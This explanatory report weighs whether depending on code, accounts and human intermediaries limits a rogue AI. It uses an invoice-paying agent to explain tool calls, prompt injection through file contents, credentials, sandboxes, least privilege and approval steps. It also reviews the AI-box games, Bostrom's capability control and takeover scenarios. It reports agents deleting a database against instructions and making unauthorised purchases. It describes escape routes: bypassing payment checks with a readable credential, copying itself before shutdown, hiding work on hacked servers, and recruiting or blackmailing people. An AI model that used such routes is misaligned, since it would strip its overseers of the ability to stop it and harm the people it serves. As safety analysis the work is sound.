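# Does acting only through code and online accounts limit what a rogue AI could do?

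## How a model's text becomes an action in the world

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. The text it produces affects the wider world only when a program executes it as a command, an online account delivers it to other people, or somebody reads it and acts on it. In this report, a "channel" is any such route.

Companies now deliberately build products that turn a model's text into actions. In an agent, a program gives the model a task and a list of available operations. The program then carries out the operations specified in the model's output and feeds back the results, repeating these steps until the model produces a final answer. Agents write software, search company files, send email and, in some cases, move money.

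People who worry about a "rogue AI" mean an agent of this kind, or a more capable successor, that does things nobody authorised. Some think its dependence on programs, accounts and people limits the harm it could do, since software can block a request, a company can close an account and a person can refuse. Others think a capable enough system would find new ways to act, or get people to provide them. Both positions concern how text leads to an effect, so it helps to walk through one ordinary case before weighing them.

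### Paying an invoice

Suppose an employee of a small firm tells the firm's office agent to pay a furniture supplier's invoice. The invoice, for €1,840, is a file in a shared folder. Researchers already test agents on nearly the same task. *AutoDojo* (2026) reproduces the list of banking tasks from *AgentDojo* (2024), a simulated environment for testing agents. The first task is to pay a bill whose details are in a text file. *AutoDojo* classes this request as leaving parameters open. The user names the file, and the model has to take the payee and the amount from its contents. Whoever wrote the invoice therefore has some influence over where the money goes.

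The model's first output is a request to read the file. The program reads it and adds the contents to the model's input. The next output is the payment request, a "tool call", which is a few lines of structured text with the name of a function and a value for each of its inputs. The relevant function is `sendMoney`, one of the banking functions that *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) lists for AgentDojo. It takes a recipient, an amount, a subject and a date. `sendMoney` is an action tool, meaning a function that changes something outside the agent, while `getBalance`, on the same list, only reads information. No money has moved yet, because the model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic puts it in *How tool use works*, part of its Claude documentation.

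A refusal can come at this stage, because developers train models to decline some requests. The model might also produce a warning that the account number differs from the one on the supplier's earlier invoices. But Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that defences inside the model affect only what an agent tends to do, not what it could do. If the model produces the call without objection, the call goes to the program.

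The program belongs to the firm, or to the vendor who sold it the agent. It takes the function name and the values from the model's text, runs the function and returns the result. A developer can add checks before the function runs, such as requiring that the payee be on a list of known suppliers, that the amount be under €2,000 and that no invoice number appear twice. These checks are optional. A ready-made "tool runner" from Anthropic executes tools automatically when the model calls them, so unless someone has written checks into the function itself, the model's call is enough to issue a payment order.

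Human approval also happens at this point, after the model has written the call and before the program runs it. The program shows the employee the payee and the amount and waits for a click. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before getting access, so that human judgement has a chance to enter. The employee can catch only problems that the screen shows and that they check for. An employee who clicks because the company name is familiar will miss a forgery that they would have stopped by comparing the account number with last year's invoices. If the firm has no approval step, the program sends the request straight to the bank.

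The bank requires a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act through an account. The bank checked a person's identity when the firm opened the account, and the agent never faces that check because it uses the existing account. The firm can block the payment at this point by issuing no credential, issuing one that only allows reading statements, or revoking the one it issued. If it does none of these, the bank cannot tell from the credential alone whether anybody at the firm wanted the payment.

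Where the credential is stored affects whether the agent can bypass the payment program. If only the payment program can read the credential, the agent can reach the bank only through that program and its checks. If the credential is in a file the agent can open, and the agent can also run code and reach the internet, it can write its own program to contact the bank directly. This would bypass the supplier list, the €2,000 cap and the employee's click.

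Finally, the bank's server checks the credential, the balance and any limits the firm has agreed with the bank, which might include requiring a second signatory above a certain sum. Requiring a second signatory applies separation of privilege, one of the design principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's paper that Levchenko (2017) reprints in *Principles*, a set of notes for a security course. If a lock needs two keys and different people hold them, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. Unlike the earlier checks, the bank's checks also run on machines the firm's agent does not control, so a bug in the firm's software does not disable them. If the payment passes, the server changes two balances and returns a confirmation, the program passes that to the model, and the model reports that it has paid the invoice. After that, the firm has to ask for the money back to correct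 a mistake.

### What an agent can reach, and what it may do there

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish affordances from permissions, which the invoice example has so far treated as one thing. An affordance is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that an AI system has available, such as internet access or an email account. A permission determines what the system may do with an affordance. The firm's connection to the bank is an affordance, and "may pay known suppliers up to €2,000" is a permission that limits how the system may use it. Stix and colleagues give the example of a system that can open a social media site and read posts but lacks permission to publish any.

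The action space is the set of all actions a system can take through its channels. It is easy to misjudge because different tools can allow the same action. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, points out that ChatGPT can access a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the user's login, or code execution with an access token. Similarly, if a firm removes `sendMoney` from its agent's tool list but leaves the agent a browser with a live bank login, the agent can still make payments. General-purpose tools such as browsers and code execution widen the action space most, and they drove much of the rise in action tools that Stein measures, from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

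A permission also needs something to enforce it. Stix and colleagues report that a coding agent deleted an entire database although its instructions forbade any changes, and that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase for a user who had only told it to find the cheapest option. In both cases the restriction was only text in the model's input, so the model could still take the action. If a spending cap is instead built into the payment program, the program rejects a call for €2,001 however the model came to produce it.

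A sandbox applies restrictions of this second sort to a program's whole environment and is meant to keep the program away from files, networks and credentials outside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandbox around Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The operating system lets the agent read and write in its working directory and blocks it from modifying files elsewhere. Network traffic has to pass through a proxy, a separate program outside the sandbox that allows connections only to approved addresses. Both restrictions are needed, because an agent under an attacker's influence could send out secret files if network access were open, and could escape the sandbox and reach the network if file access were open. In the version that runs on Anthropic's servers, the key to the user's code repository also stays outside the sandbox. A proxy attaches the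 key to a request only after checking, for instance, that the agent is writing only to the branch the user configured.

A sandbox for the office agent might give it access to the invoice folder, let it connect only to the payment program, and keep the bank credential out. That would stop the agent from contacting the bank with a program of its own. It would not stop payment of a forged invoice, because the money would go through the payment program, which the firm deliberately let the agent use. Anthropic now treats approving an address as granting every function that someone can reach through it, and that seems the right way to treat any opening in a sandbox.

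Isolation can make an agent less useful. When Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat product, it does so in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The possible damage is small, but the agent has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files. Anthropic first ran everything in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so any failure at start-up made the product unusable. The virtual machine also kept corporate security software from seeing what the agent was doing. But people can supervise a well-confined agent less closely. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut the number of approval requests by 84%.

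### Least privilege and its costs

The standard rule in computer security for how small the action space should be is the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with only the privileges needed to complete the job. It is another of the 1975 principles that Levchenko reprints. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from accident or error.

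For an agent, the principle applies at several levels at once. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five, and the invoice gives each of them something to do:

- Tool inventory: the payment function appears on the agent's list only when there is something to pay.
- Invocation: the program checks that the current step needs the call.
- Argument: the program checks the payee and the amount.
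- Data: the bank's reply contains a confirmation and leaves out the rest of the account history.
- Delegation: if the agent hands the reading of the invoice to a helper agent, the helper gets no right to pay.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) adds that any extra permission should expire as soon as the agent finishes the action that needed it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that developers tie permissions to the current task rather than to the agent's standing identity, and require explicit authorisation for anything beyond that task.

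*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) found that, in practice, an agent typically has access to all of its tools, whether or not the task needs them. This is partly because a language model can do the work of many different programs, so its needs are harder to specify than those of a conventional program with a stated function. Agents also tend to choose tools with more privileges than a task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents over 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases when a less privileged one would have sufficed. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) examines two remedies, security instructions in the prompt and further training to use higher privileges only as a last resort. Both try to change the model's tendencies without restricting its access,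 so the firm would still want the checks in its payment program.

Tight permissions also have drawbacks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends that developers measure false denials, burden on users and delay alongside the attacks prevented. If the furniture supplier changes banks, for example, a strict payee list blocks payment of an honest invoice until somebody updates the list by hand. Software could avoid this manual work by deriving the permissions from the employee's request. But requests are ambiguous, and a manipulated one may cover more than the employee meant.

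The main drawback of human approval is delay. Anthropic notes that approval requests interrupt the work, that the agent sits idle until someone clicks, and that people grow less attentive as the requests accumulate. An agent that needs a click for every payment cannot clear a backlog overnight. Approval also depends on the approver understanding the request. A bookkeeper can judge a payee and an amount, but Anthropic does not expect the average office worker to judge shell commands, so it gave Cowork a fixed boundary instead of case-by-case approval.

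Stix and colleagues advise restricting a system's affordances and permissions, but acknowledge that this makes the system less useful. They expect economic and strategic pressure to loosen the restrictions to grow as systems improve.

### Rogue behaviour and loss of control

Rogue behaviour is action by an AI system outside what its developer or user authorised, whatever the cause. The definition deliberately leaves out intent. If the office agent pays €1,840 to the wrong account, the model may have misread a digit, followed a hidden instruction in the invoice, or acquired an objective of its own in training that the payment served. In each case the bank's server receives the same request, and the €2,000 cap applies in the same way. Stix and colleagues draw a related distinction between misalignment and what they call pure malfunctions, which they argue would still occasionally occur even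 if someone solved the alignment problem.

The cause of a harmful action affects how hard a system will try to get around a limit. A system that has only misread a digit will not search another folder for a credential when it is blocked.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Stix and colleagues sort the outcomes that writers have filed under this name into three degrees:

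| Degree | Harm | Can people contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some damage or inconvenience, below about $1.4 billion | Yes, fairly easily |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Yes, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent, such as human extinction | No |

The $1.4 billion threshold is adjusted for inflation from a 2011 risk assessment led by the US Department of Homeland Security, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. The losses from the deleted database and the unwanted purchase fall far below that threshold, as would the loss if an agent emptied the furniture buyer's bank account. Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control proper, but they say some deviations may be early warnings. One example they cite of bounded loss of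 control is a fictional scenario in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow drastically until people take the systems offline, and recovery takes a long time.

The scheme rests on little evidence. Stix and colleagues extracted 40 loss-of-control scenarios from 130 works, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Eight of those were classed as bounded and four as strict. They meant to rate each scenario on both severity and the difficulty of interrupting the harm, but they used the same dollar estimate for both. The scenarios are therefore ranked only by economic damage, and the last column of the table is more a definition than a finding. Distinguishing the degrees of loss of control is still useful, because the same safeguard can be excellent against one and irrelevant to another.

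### Which outcome, how capable a system, which channels

Whether acting only through code and online accounts limits what a rogue AI could do depends on the outcome in question. A €2,000 payment cap limits the loss from a wrong payment, but it doesn't constrain an agent inside a power company's control system, where other limits apply. Similarly, a good record of handling invoices is little evidence of whether a system could cause a catastrophe.

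The answer also depends on how capable the system is. A correct and complete check in the payment program stops any agent, however capable, but real checks have gaps that a more capable agent may find. Anthropic reports that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Stix and colleagues consider it plausible that much more advanced systems will circumvent such restrictions or persuade people to lift them. They also found no agreement among researchers on which capabilities, or what level of them, would be enough for loss of control.

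What an agent can do also depends on which channels are open to it. An agent with read-only access to the bank cannot pay anyone. Anthropic similarly notes that an agent that can only read a database is fit for much wider deployment than one that can write to live systems. But if the read-only agent can also send email, it can ask the bookkeeper to make a payment. Even without email, as Stein observes, an agent that has only reasoning tools can deceive its users, although it cannot act itself. An inventory of an agent's channels therefore has to include the people who read its output.

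## Arguments that limited channels limit the harm

People who expect limited channels to limit the harm argue that an AI's abilities have no effect without access. The model behind the firm's office agent could also run in a chat window without tools, or inside a power company's control software. Its skills would be the same in each place, but the worst thing it could do would differ enormously. In their view, the interface, which people control, matters more than the model's intelligence.

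Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, include this point in a general account of how AI could contribute to a catastrophe. They argue that capability, autonomy and access together give a system acting on its own the potential for serious effects outside the model. Capability is what the system can do in the setting where it is deployed. Autonomy is how far it can select and carry out actions with little human intervention. Access is the set of channels that lead from its output to the outside world. They add persistence (how long a process keeps going) and strategic competence (how well the system anticipates and adapts to people who oppose it).

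Sienicki and Sienicki's formula for combining these five properties is a placeholder, with no weights or scale. It helps to organise questions, but nobody could use it to work out how dangerous a particular agent is. They reject using a single product for all cases, which would give zero whenever access was zero. A criminal can get dangerous help from a system with almost no autonomy, and one brief action can do lasting damage without any persistence.

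Access does seem different from the other properties, since a model with no channels has no effects. But nobody would deploy such a model, because nobody could read its answers. Once one person can read a model's answers, its access is above zero, and the argument doesn't establish how fast the possible harm grows from there. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that operators may expand a system's role over time, so restrictions at launch are weak evidence of what the restrictions will be a year later.

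The view that limited channels limit the harm is more convincing as a claim about obstacles. Someone other than the model controls each channel and can set limits on it that may hold however clever the model is. A plan that depends on ten channels fails if even one of those limits holds. One objection is that a capable system can choose among plans and may find one that needs only two badly guarded channels.

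### How much influence a gate lets through

Information theory offers a way to put a number on access. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), proposed a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings, whatever it happens to be trying to achieve. Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and the later states it can sense:

$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S'), \qquad I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$$

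Here $A$ is the agent's action and $S'$ is what its sensors register afterwards. $H(S')$ is an observer's uncertainty about $S'$, in bits, and $H(S' \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the observer learns the action. The difference is how much knowing the action reduces the observer's uncertainty. The maximum is over every possible way $p(a)$ of choosing actions, so the measure describes what the agent could bring about, even if it rarely does.

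An agent with four buttons, each of which lights a different lamp that it can see, can produce four states, so its empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If two of the buttons light the same lamp, it can produce only three states, and its empowerment falls to about 1.6 bits. If the lamps come on at random whatever the agent presses, its empowerment is zero.

Now suppose that everything the agent does has to pass through a gate with $k$ possible outcomes, and that the later state depends on the agent only through the gate's outcome $G$. Then

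$$I(A;S') \le I(A;G) \le H(G) \le \log_2 k$$

The first inequality holds because nothing that happens after the gate can add information about the action. The others hold because a variable with $k$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits. A gate with sixteen outcomes therefore passes at most four bits per use, and a gate that can only approve or reject passes at most one. The bound does not depend on the model's capability, so it appeals to people who want limits that still hold for more capable models.

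Few real approval steps are gates of this kind, though. The one-bit bound applies if the employee has already fixed the payee and the amount, and the agent only recommends paying or holding. In the invoice example, the model writes the payment and the employee accepts or refuses it, so the possible outcomes include every payment she would accept. With 50 approved suppliers and whole-euro amounts up to €2,000, there are 100,000 possible payments plus refusal, or about 16.6 bits. Influence also accumulates, so a hundred pay-or-hold decisions can carry up to a hundred bits. The wording of a request may also change what the employee believes about a supplier even if she refuses the request, and that effect bypasses the gate.

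A more basic problem is that bits measure how many outcomes an agent can choose between, not how harmful those outcomes are. One bit can decide whether a utility cuts the power to a city. Sienicki and Sienicki note that in a sufficiently vulnerable system, a single action could start failures that continue after the AI stops acting. By contrast, an agent that picks a desktop wallpaper from a million images has almost 20 bits of influence and harms nobody. Lowering the firm's payment cap from €2,000 to €1,000 removes only one of the 16.6 bits but halves the largest possible loss from a single payment. Empowerment also excludes any effect the agent cannot later sense, such as the damage done by letters it posts and never hears about again.

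Narrow gates are still worth having, mainly because a designer can inspect them. When a gate allows only two outcomes, the designer can check beforehand whether either would be intolerable. Nobody can check 100,001 outcomes one at a time, so the designer needs a rule, such as the cap, that limits how bad the worst one can be.

### Experiments, factories and institutions

The argument from friction is that even if an AI system has some channels, it can't do anything large with them quickly, because experiments, construction and institutions take time that faster thinking does not remove. If a project needs four years of thinking and six years of building and testing, a system that thinks a hundred times faster still needs a little over six years.

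In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI, technology journalist Timothy B. Lee disputes the claim that superhuman intelligence would give an AI overwhelming power over the physical world. He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI, one far beyond human ability, would kill everyone. Lee agrees that developers cannot design models to follow human wishes predictably, and he expects enough progress over the next decade that people should take superhuman AI seriously now.

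Part of Lee's argument uses the book's reasoning against its conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that engineers grow AI models through training without understanding what develops inside them, and that no observer, however clever, can predict the results of such processes. They compare this with evolution, where nobody could have predicted the peacock's tail. Yet they guess that a superintelligent system would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. Lee thinks living organisms are complex in the same way as trained models, so even a superhuman designer would have to experiment. He expects the same to be true of wars, elections and cultural change.

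He gave a more concrete example in the discussion under an earlier essay at Understanding AI. A million AI systems thinking at a hundred times human speed could design a rocket much faster than a team of engineers, but somebody would still have to build and test it. Simulation can't fully replace physical tests, because nobody can simulate a launch atom by atom. Every practical simulation relies on simplifying assumptions, which engineers check by comparing the results with a physical test. A supplier might also deliver a part that doesn't match its specification, and the simulation would then differ from the rocket that was actually built.

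A reader in the same discussion replied that tests and data are partly interchangeable. Engineers can build a skyscraper successfully on the first try because earlier projects have taught them enough. A superintelligent system could draw on all the recorded experiments in every field. It could still run tests and stay ahead of people, as long as it needed few enough and ran them quickly enough or in parallel.

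This reply weakens the simple arithmetic, because the six years shrink if better thinking reduces the number of tests. But the reply works best where people have already built many similar things, as with skyscrapers. Lee's dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares is about custom organisms and self-replicating factories, for which there is no comparable record. Neither side has a way to estimate how many experiments a superhuman scientist would need there.

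Another reader, at Understanding AI, objected to the claim that unpredictable systems are beyond control. In an unstable system a small push can have a large effect, so somebody who keeps measuring and correcting may be able to steer it without forecasting far ahead. Engineers do stabilise chaotic systems this way, but they need continuous measurements and a way to intervene at the right moment, so the controller must already have good access. The objection therefore shows more about what an AI could do with broad channels than about how it would get them.

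A comment on *superintelligence is not omniscience* has a similar gap. The commenter accepts that even a superintelligent system could not know everything, but thinks there is ample room to exceed human ability. Their example is an AI that matches the work of 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each running at a hundred times human speed. Such a system could surely do a great deal without perfect foresight. But the example also includes trillions of remotely operated robot bodies, and the friction argument is about how long it would take to get them.

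### Starting without an army

Lee's other main argument in Understanding AI is that a rogue AI would start with far fewer material resources than its opponents. In chess, which Yudkowsky and Soares often use as a comparison, both players start with the same pieces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. A rogue AI would instead face governments and large companies that already hold the money, land, weapons and factories and would not want to give them up. Lee observes that physicists such as Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped the United States build the atomic bomb, yet Roosevelt and Truman kept control of the war effort. The physicists' ideas became a weapon only because a government mobilised vast resources to enrich uranium.

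In a discussion at Understanding AI, Lee also considered how a rogue system might overcome the disadvantage if it had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers and was trying to build an army. Almost everywhere in the developed world, it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and hear about the factory's purpose. It would have to recruit skilled workers, some of whom would realise what they were making and report it. On a deserted island, it would have to build ports and airports first, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops could produce small arms, but Lee doubts that they could produce the heavy equipment needed to win a global war.

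Readers replied that the system could use arrangements people already trust. One pointed out that a person can earn money in a remote job and then hire others to do physical work in cities that person never visits. Another described an Amazon warehouse where workers take items off shelves and pack them as software directs. If a rogue system controlled the software, the workers could send its parcels without noticing anything odd. A laboratory trial with novices has examined a separate question, how well remote instructions substitute for skill in biology.

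Lee called the examples good ones but did not see how anyone could get from diverted parcels and consumer drones to taking over the world. The reader answered that an AI that interfered with traffic, voting or travel, and pushed countries closer to nuclear war as a side effect, would be bad enough. Each seems right about a different outcome. Friction is a serious obstacle to building a new army in secret, but it does much less to prevent harm through warehouses, power grids or payment systems that are already running, because other people have already spent the years and money to build them. Extinction would be harder still to cause. RAND's analysts list several conditions that a system would have to meet together, and Sienicki and Sienicki argue that even a global disaster would need some further mechanism to reach every surviving population.

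Lee accepts that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, so he proposes keeping it away from weapons and other key infrastructure. His argument therefore depends on whole societies applying a kind of least privilege, which has the same drawbacks that the office agent's owner faces on a small scale. A reader sympathetic to research on aligning AI with human values complained that keeping AI out of the physical world would give up much of its economic benefit. If that reader is right, companies will press hard for exceptions.

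People would also have AI systems on their side. Lee notes that someone playing against a chess program can run a copy of it and play the copy's moves, which gives about an even chance of winning. He expects rival developers to catch up with the first superhuman system within months, so a rogue AI would face people advised by the second-best AI. This is a good answer to scenarios in which one system outwits people who have no AI help. But it depends on the advisers not sharing the rogue AI's fault. People would have least reason to trust a copy of the rogue system, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that deployments built on shared models or infrastructure may share vulnerabilities.

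### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, extend the friction argument from single projects to the whole economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the adoption of those methods, and argue that people, organisations and institutions set the pace of adoption. They also distinguish capability from power. The blogger dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, finds the main disagreement in a diagram from their essay, which compares two routes from rising capability to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that greater capability brings greater power, so they concentrate on keeping control of powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor question that assumption, and think safety depends largely on institutions, incentives and regulation, which affect whether a capable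 system gets power at all.

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan treats the internet as a precedent for generative AI. Most knowledge work now goes through the internet, an idea that would have sounded crazy when the internet was new. The change took a few decades, had small effects on productivity, and devastated some professions while supporting workers in the vast majority of jobs. He expects generative AI to follow a similar course, and most human tasks to eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it.

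*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that gradual effects do not make a technology normal. A technology can spread slowly at first and still differ from its predecessors in ways that matter later. The profit motive and the rivalry between the United States and China may also shorten the delays, as dkalish expects. Stein measured a rapid shift towards action tools, which suggests that one relevant kind of adoption can move much faster than the internet precedent implies.

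Adoption is also slow on average, but a rogue system needs only some of the early adopters. If nine power companies in ten keep agents out of their control rooms, the tenth is still exposed. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger against a sudden loss of control everywhere than against a severe incident at one careless organisation. Slow adoption does give regulators and other companies time to learn from such an incident.

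### Systems with no reason to start

Another argument is that a system never trained to affect the physical world has no motive to do so, even if its channels would allow it. The rules of Go let a player put stones almost anywhere, so AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players, could in principle have spelled out a threat in stones and frightened its opponent into resigning. It never did, and more computing power or a bigger board would not have changed that. Its developers trained it on games of Go, which taught it about positions and moves but nothing about people who can be frightened. A system can therefore be able to make a move without representing what that move would do outside the game.

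The same reasoning applies to a system that answers questions about the stock market and can look things up on Wikipedia. The system might be able to reach other computers through a security flaw in Wikipedia's software. But if its developers rewarded only accurate answers, training never favoured searching for such a flaw. The system would search for one only if it developed, after release, an inclination that training had not rewarded. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has long written about advanced technology, more broadly criticises researchers who assume that any sufficiently capable problem-solver will resemble an animal. Evolution shaped animals as single actors that had to survive to reproduce. AI systems have no such history, so a drive to survive or expand is a possibility that researchers have to argue for rather than assume.

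AlphaGo is a poor guide to language models, however. It could not learn intimidation because its training included no people to intimidate. A Go program trained against accurate simulations of nervous human players might well learn to win by scaring them. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, which includes threats, frauds, sales techniques and descriptions of security flaws.

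The premise also no longer fits the systems that people give these channels to. Developers train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, many of which involve running code, browsing the web and using other software. An agent that has learned to complete purchases has learned to cause a physical effect, the delivery of a parcel. An agent could also seek power even if nobody trained it to. Sienicki and Sienicki explain how resources, continued operation or freedom of action could help a system finish some other task. They add that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that formal results about optimal decision-makers do not show that trained models will behave the same way.

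The argument from training gives some reassurance about a narrow system that only predicts or answers questions, but little about an agent with a bank login. It also doesn't apply to aims a system acquires after training, through a hidden instruction or a malicious user's request.

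## Arguments that a superintelligent system would find channels

People were arguing about how to confine a superintelligent AI long before there were any AI agents to confine. An early proposal was to run the AI on sealed hardware whose only channel was a text connection to its programmers, and to keep it there until they were convinced it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an AI much smarter than the programmers would talk them into letting it out. His opponents replied that they would refuse, whatever it said.

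### The box games

In 2002 Yudkowsky played the part of an AI trying to persuade a "gatekeeper" to release it, over at least two hours of private text chat. According to his page on the games, he played Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, and agreed to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept the AI in. He won both games and has refused to say how, and the rules forbid both players to reveal anything except the outcome.

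Some of the rules, which he wrote down after the second game, make escape harder than it would be in reality. The AI player can't offer real money, and the gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly. The AI player doesn't win if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint for a machine that a real AI could use to escape. Other rules make escape easier. One gatekeeper has sole authority, must keep talking and can't consult friends. The AI player also supplies the results of any test the gatekeeper claims to run. A real laboratory could require several people to agree, end the conversation and do its own testing.

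Other people have played since. Tuxedage, who has played both parts, reports two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* says that people playing the AI win about half the time, and calls this surprising because they have only a few hours to wear down the gatekeeper's commitment and the gatekeeper can win by refusing every time.

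These results can't be used to estimate how often real gatekeepers would release a confined AI, because the players were self-selected, most of the conversations are secret, and the gatekeepers had almost nothing to lose. Yudkowsky calls them "strictly anecdotal evidence". The results do count against the claim that no gatekeeper could ever be persuaded to release an AI, because one counterexample is enough. Researchers have since run controlled experiments on persuasion by AI models, which are much better evidence.

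### Bostrom on capability control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the box into a wider scheme in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguished methods that limit what an AI can do from methods that shape what it wants, and called the first group capability control. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists four main methods:

- Boxing restricts the AI's interaction with the outside world. It has to leave some interaction, or the AI is useless, and small unintended interactions are hard to eliminate.
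- Incentives make cooperation worth the AI's while, for example through rewards that its operators control.
- Stunting limits the AI's abilities or its information. A strong system may infer a lot from very little, and one weak enough to be safe may be too weak to be useful.
- Tripwires are tests that the AI doesn't know about, with a shutdown if it crosses some boundary.

According to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies' account of his book, Bostrom thought developers would have to put such controls in place before an AI became superintelligent, because it might be impossible to impose them afterwards. He also expected a boxed AI to get out eventually. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* quotes his explanation that "Human beings are not secure systems", least of all against a superintelligent persuader.

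*Superintelligence 13* adds that even if confinement works, boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to delay the problem, because somebody less careful may build an unconfined system in the meantime. But according to the same summary, this may be too pessimistic, since a confined AI might be nearly as useful as a trustworthy one, or at least help people reach a more stable situation.

The science writer Brian Clegg thought Bostrom had neglected the simplest remedy, which is to pull the plug, if necessary at the power station. This works as long as people know where the system is running and notice the trouble in time. The Spectator raises a similar objection, that an AI which has to trick or bribe people is still vulnerable to them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer that the AI could copy itself elsewhere before anyone shut it down. Pulling the plug is therefore a good safeguard only until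 the system has found somewhere else to run.

### Alice and the remote worker

By 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they considered the idea of keeping an AI isolated in a box outdated. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the book's website, points out that companies connect their models to the internet, let them run code and offer them access to people's email, because such products make money. A company that refused to do this would lose ground to its competitors.

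Yudkowsky and Soares also think confining an AI would fail if anyone tried it. An AI buried under a dozen metres of concrete is safe, but nobody can use it to cure cancer. Suppose instead that it may talk to one person, Alice, who will build the new technology it designs. If the technology is beyond human invention, Alice will have to carry out many steps she doesn't understand. The AI can then act in the physical world through her without manipulating her, because her job is to follow its instructions.

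The argument is convincing for instructions nobody can check, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion that letting an AI affect the world in useful ways means losing the safety of the box altogether. Some useful outputs are much easier to check than to produce. A small program can verify every step of a mathematical proof that no human could have found, and Alice can reject any proof that fails. But to learn what a new microbe does, she would have to release it or test it at length. Keeping an AI in the box therefore sacrifices a great deal of its usefulness in some fields and fairly little in others.

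In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI with internet access can do anything a remote worker or a hacker could do from a computer. For physical tasks, it could pay people, blackmail them, trick them or just ask for help, much as crime bosses have run their empires from prison. It could also take over robots by hacking them or deceiving their owners. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent system might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

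The comparison with a remote worker works well for actions such as sending email, writing software and placing orders, but less well for legal and social standing. A remote worker has a passport, a bank account and an employer who has met them, at least on video. An AI with the same internet connection starts with none of these and would have to borrow, steal or fake them wherever a service checks identity. Experiments can test whether current models are able to do this.

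### Karnofsky's version without superintelligence

Holden Karnofsky thinks the danger doesn't depend on any system being smarter than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely could do, and asks how many copies its developer could run.

The calculation rests on the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. Karnofsky assumes that training takes $10^{30}$ operations, and that one copy working at human speed needs $10^{14}$ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run

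$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds of work} \approx 300\ \text{million years}.$$

That is roughly 300 million copies working for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, rent more hardware and find more efficient ways to run themselves, so the number could grow into the billions.

He took both inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated the computing power needed for AI able to transform the economy. Both are very uncertain, but the argument holds even if they are off by a lot. If a copy cost ten times as much to run and training cost the same, there would be 30 million copies, which is still many times the workforce of any company.

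Karnofsky's argument depends more on the assumption that the copies work together. He stipulates this and leaves the question of why AI systems would turn on people to other essays. The previous section discussed the hope that people would have AI systems on their side. Karnofsky's answer is that if the systems advising people are part of the conspiracy, all the people face all the AIs. His case is much weaker if those systems are not part of it.

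People could still attack or switch off the few sites that hold most of the servers, so Karnofsky thinks the systems would first need a safe place to operate. Human allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, and the authorities would find it hard to tell the operation from an ordinary business. Or the systems could exploit security holes to make a company's servers appear to be doing profitable work while the servers did something else. From such a base, the systems could recruit more people, develop weapons and build up military equipment.

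He thinks limiting the number of copies doesn't remove the problem. If there were only a few human-level systems, one that got loose would find plenty of computing power for rent and little competition for it. It would need to break into enough servers to copy itself a few times, and then find some people to rent more servers.

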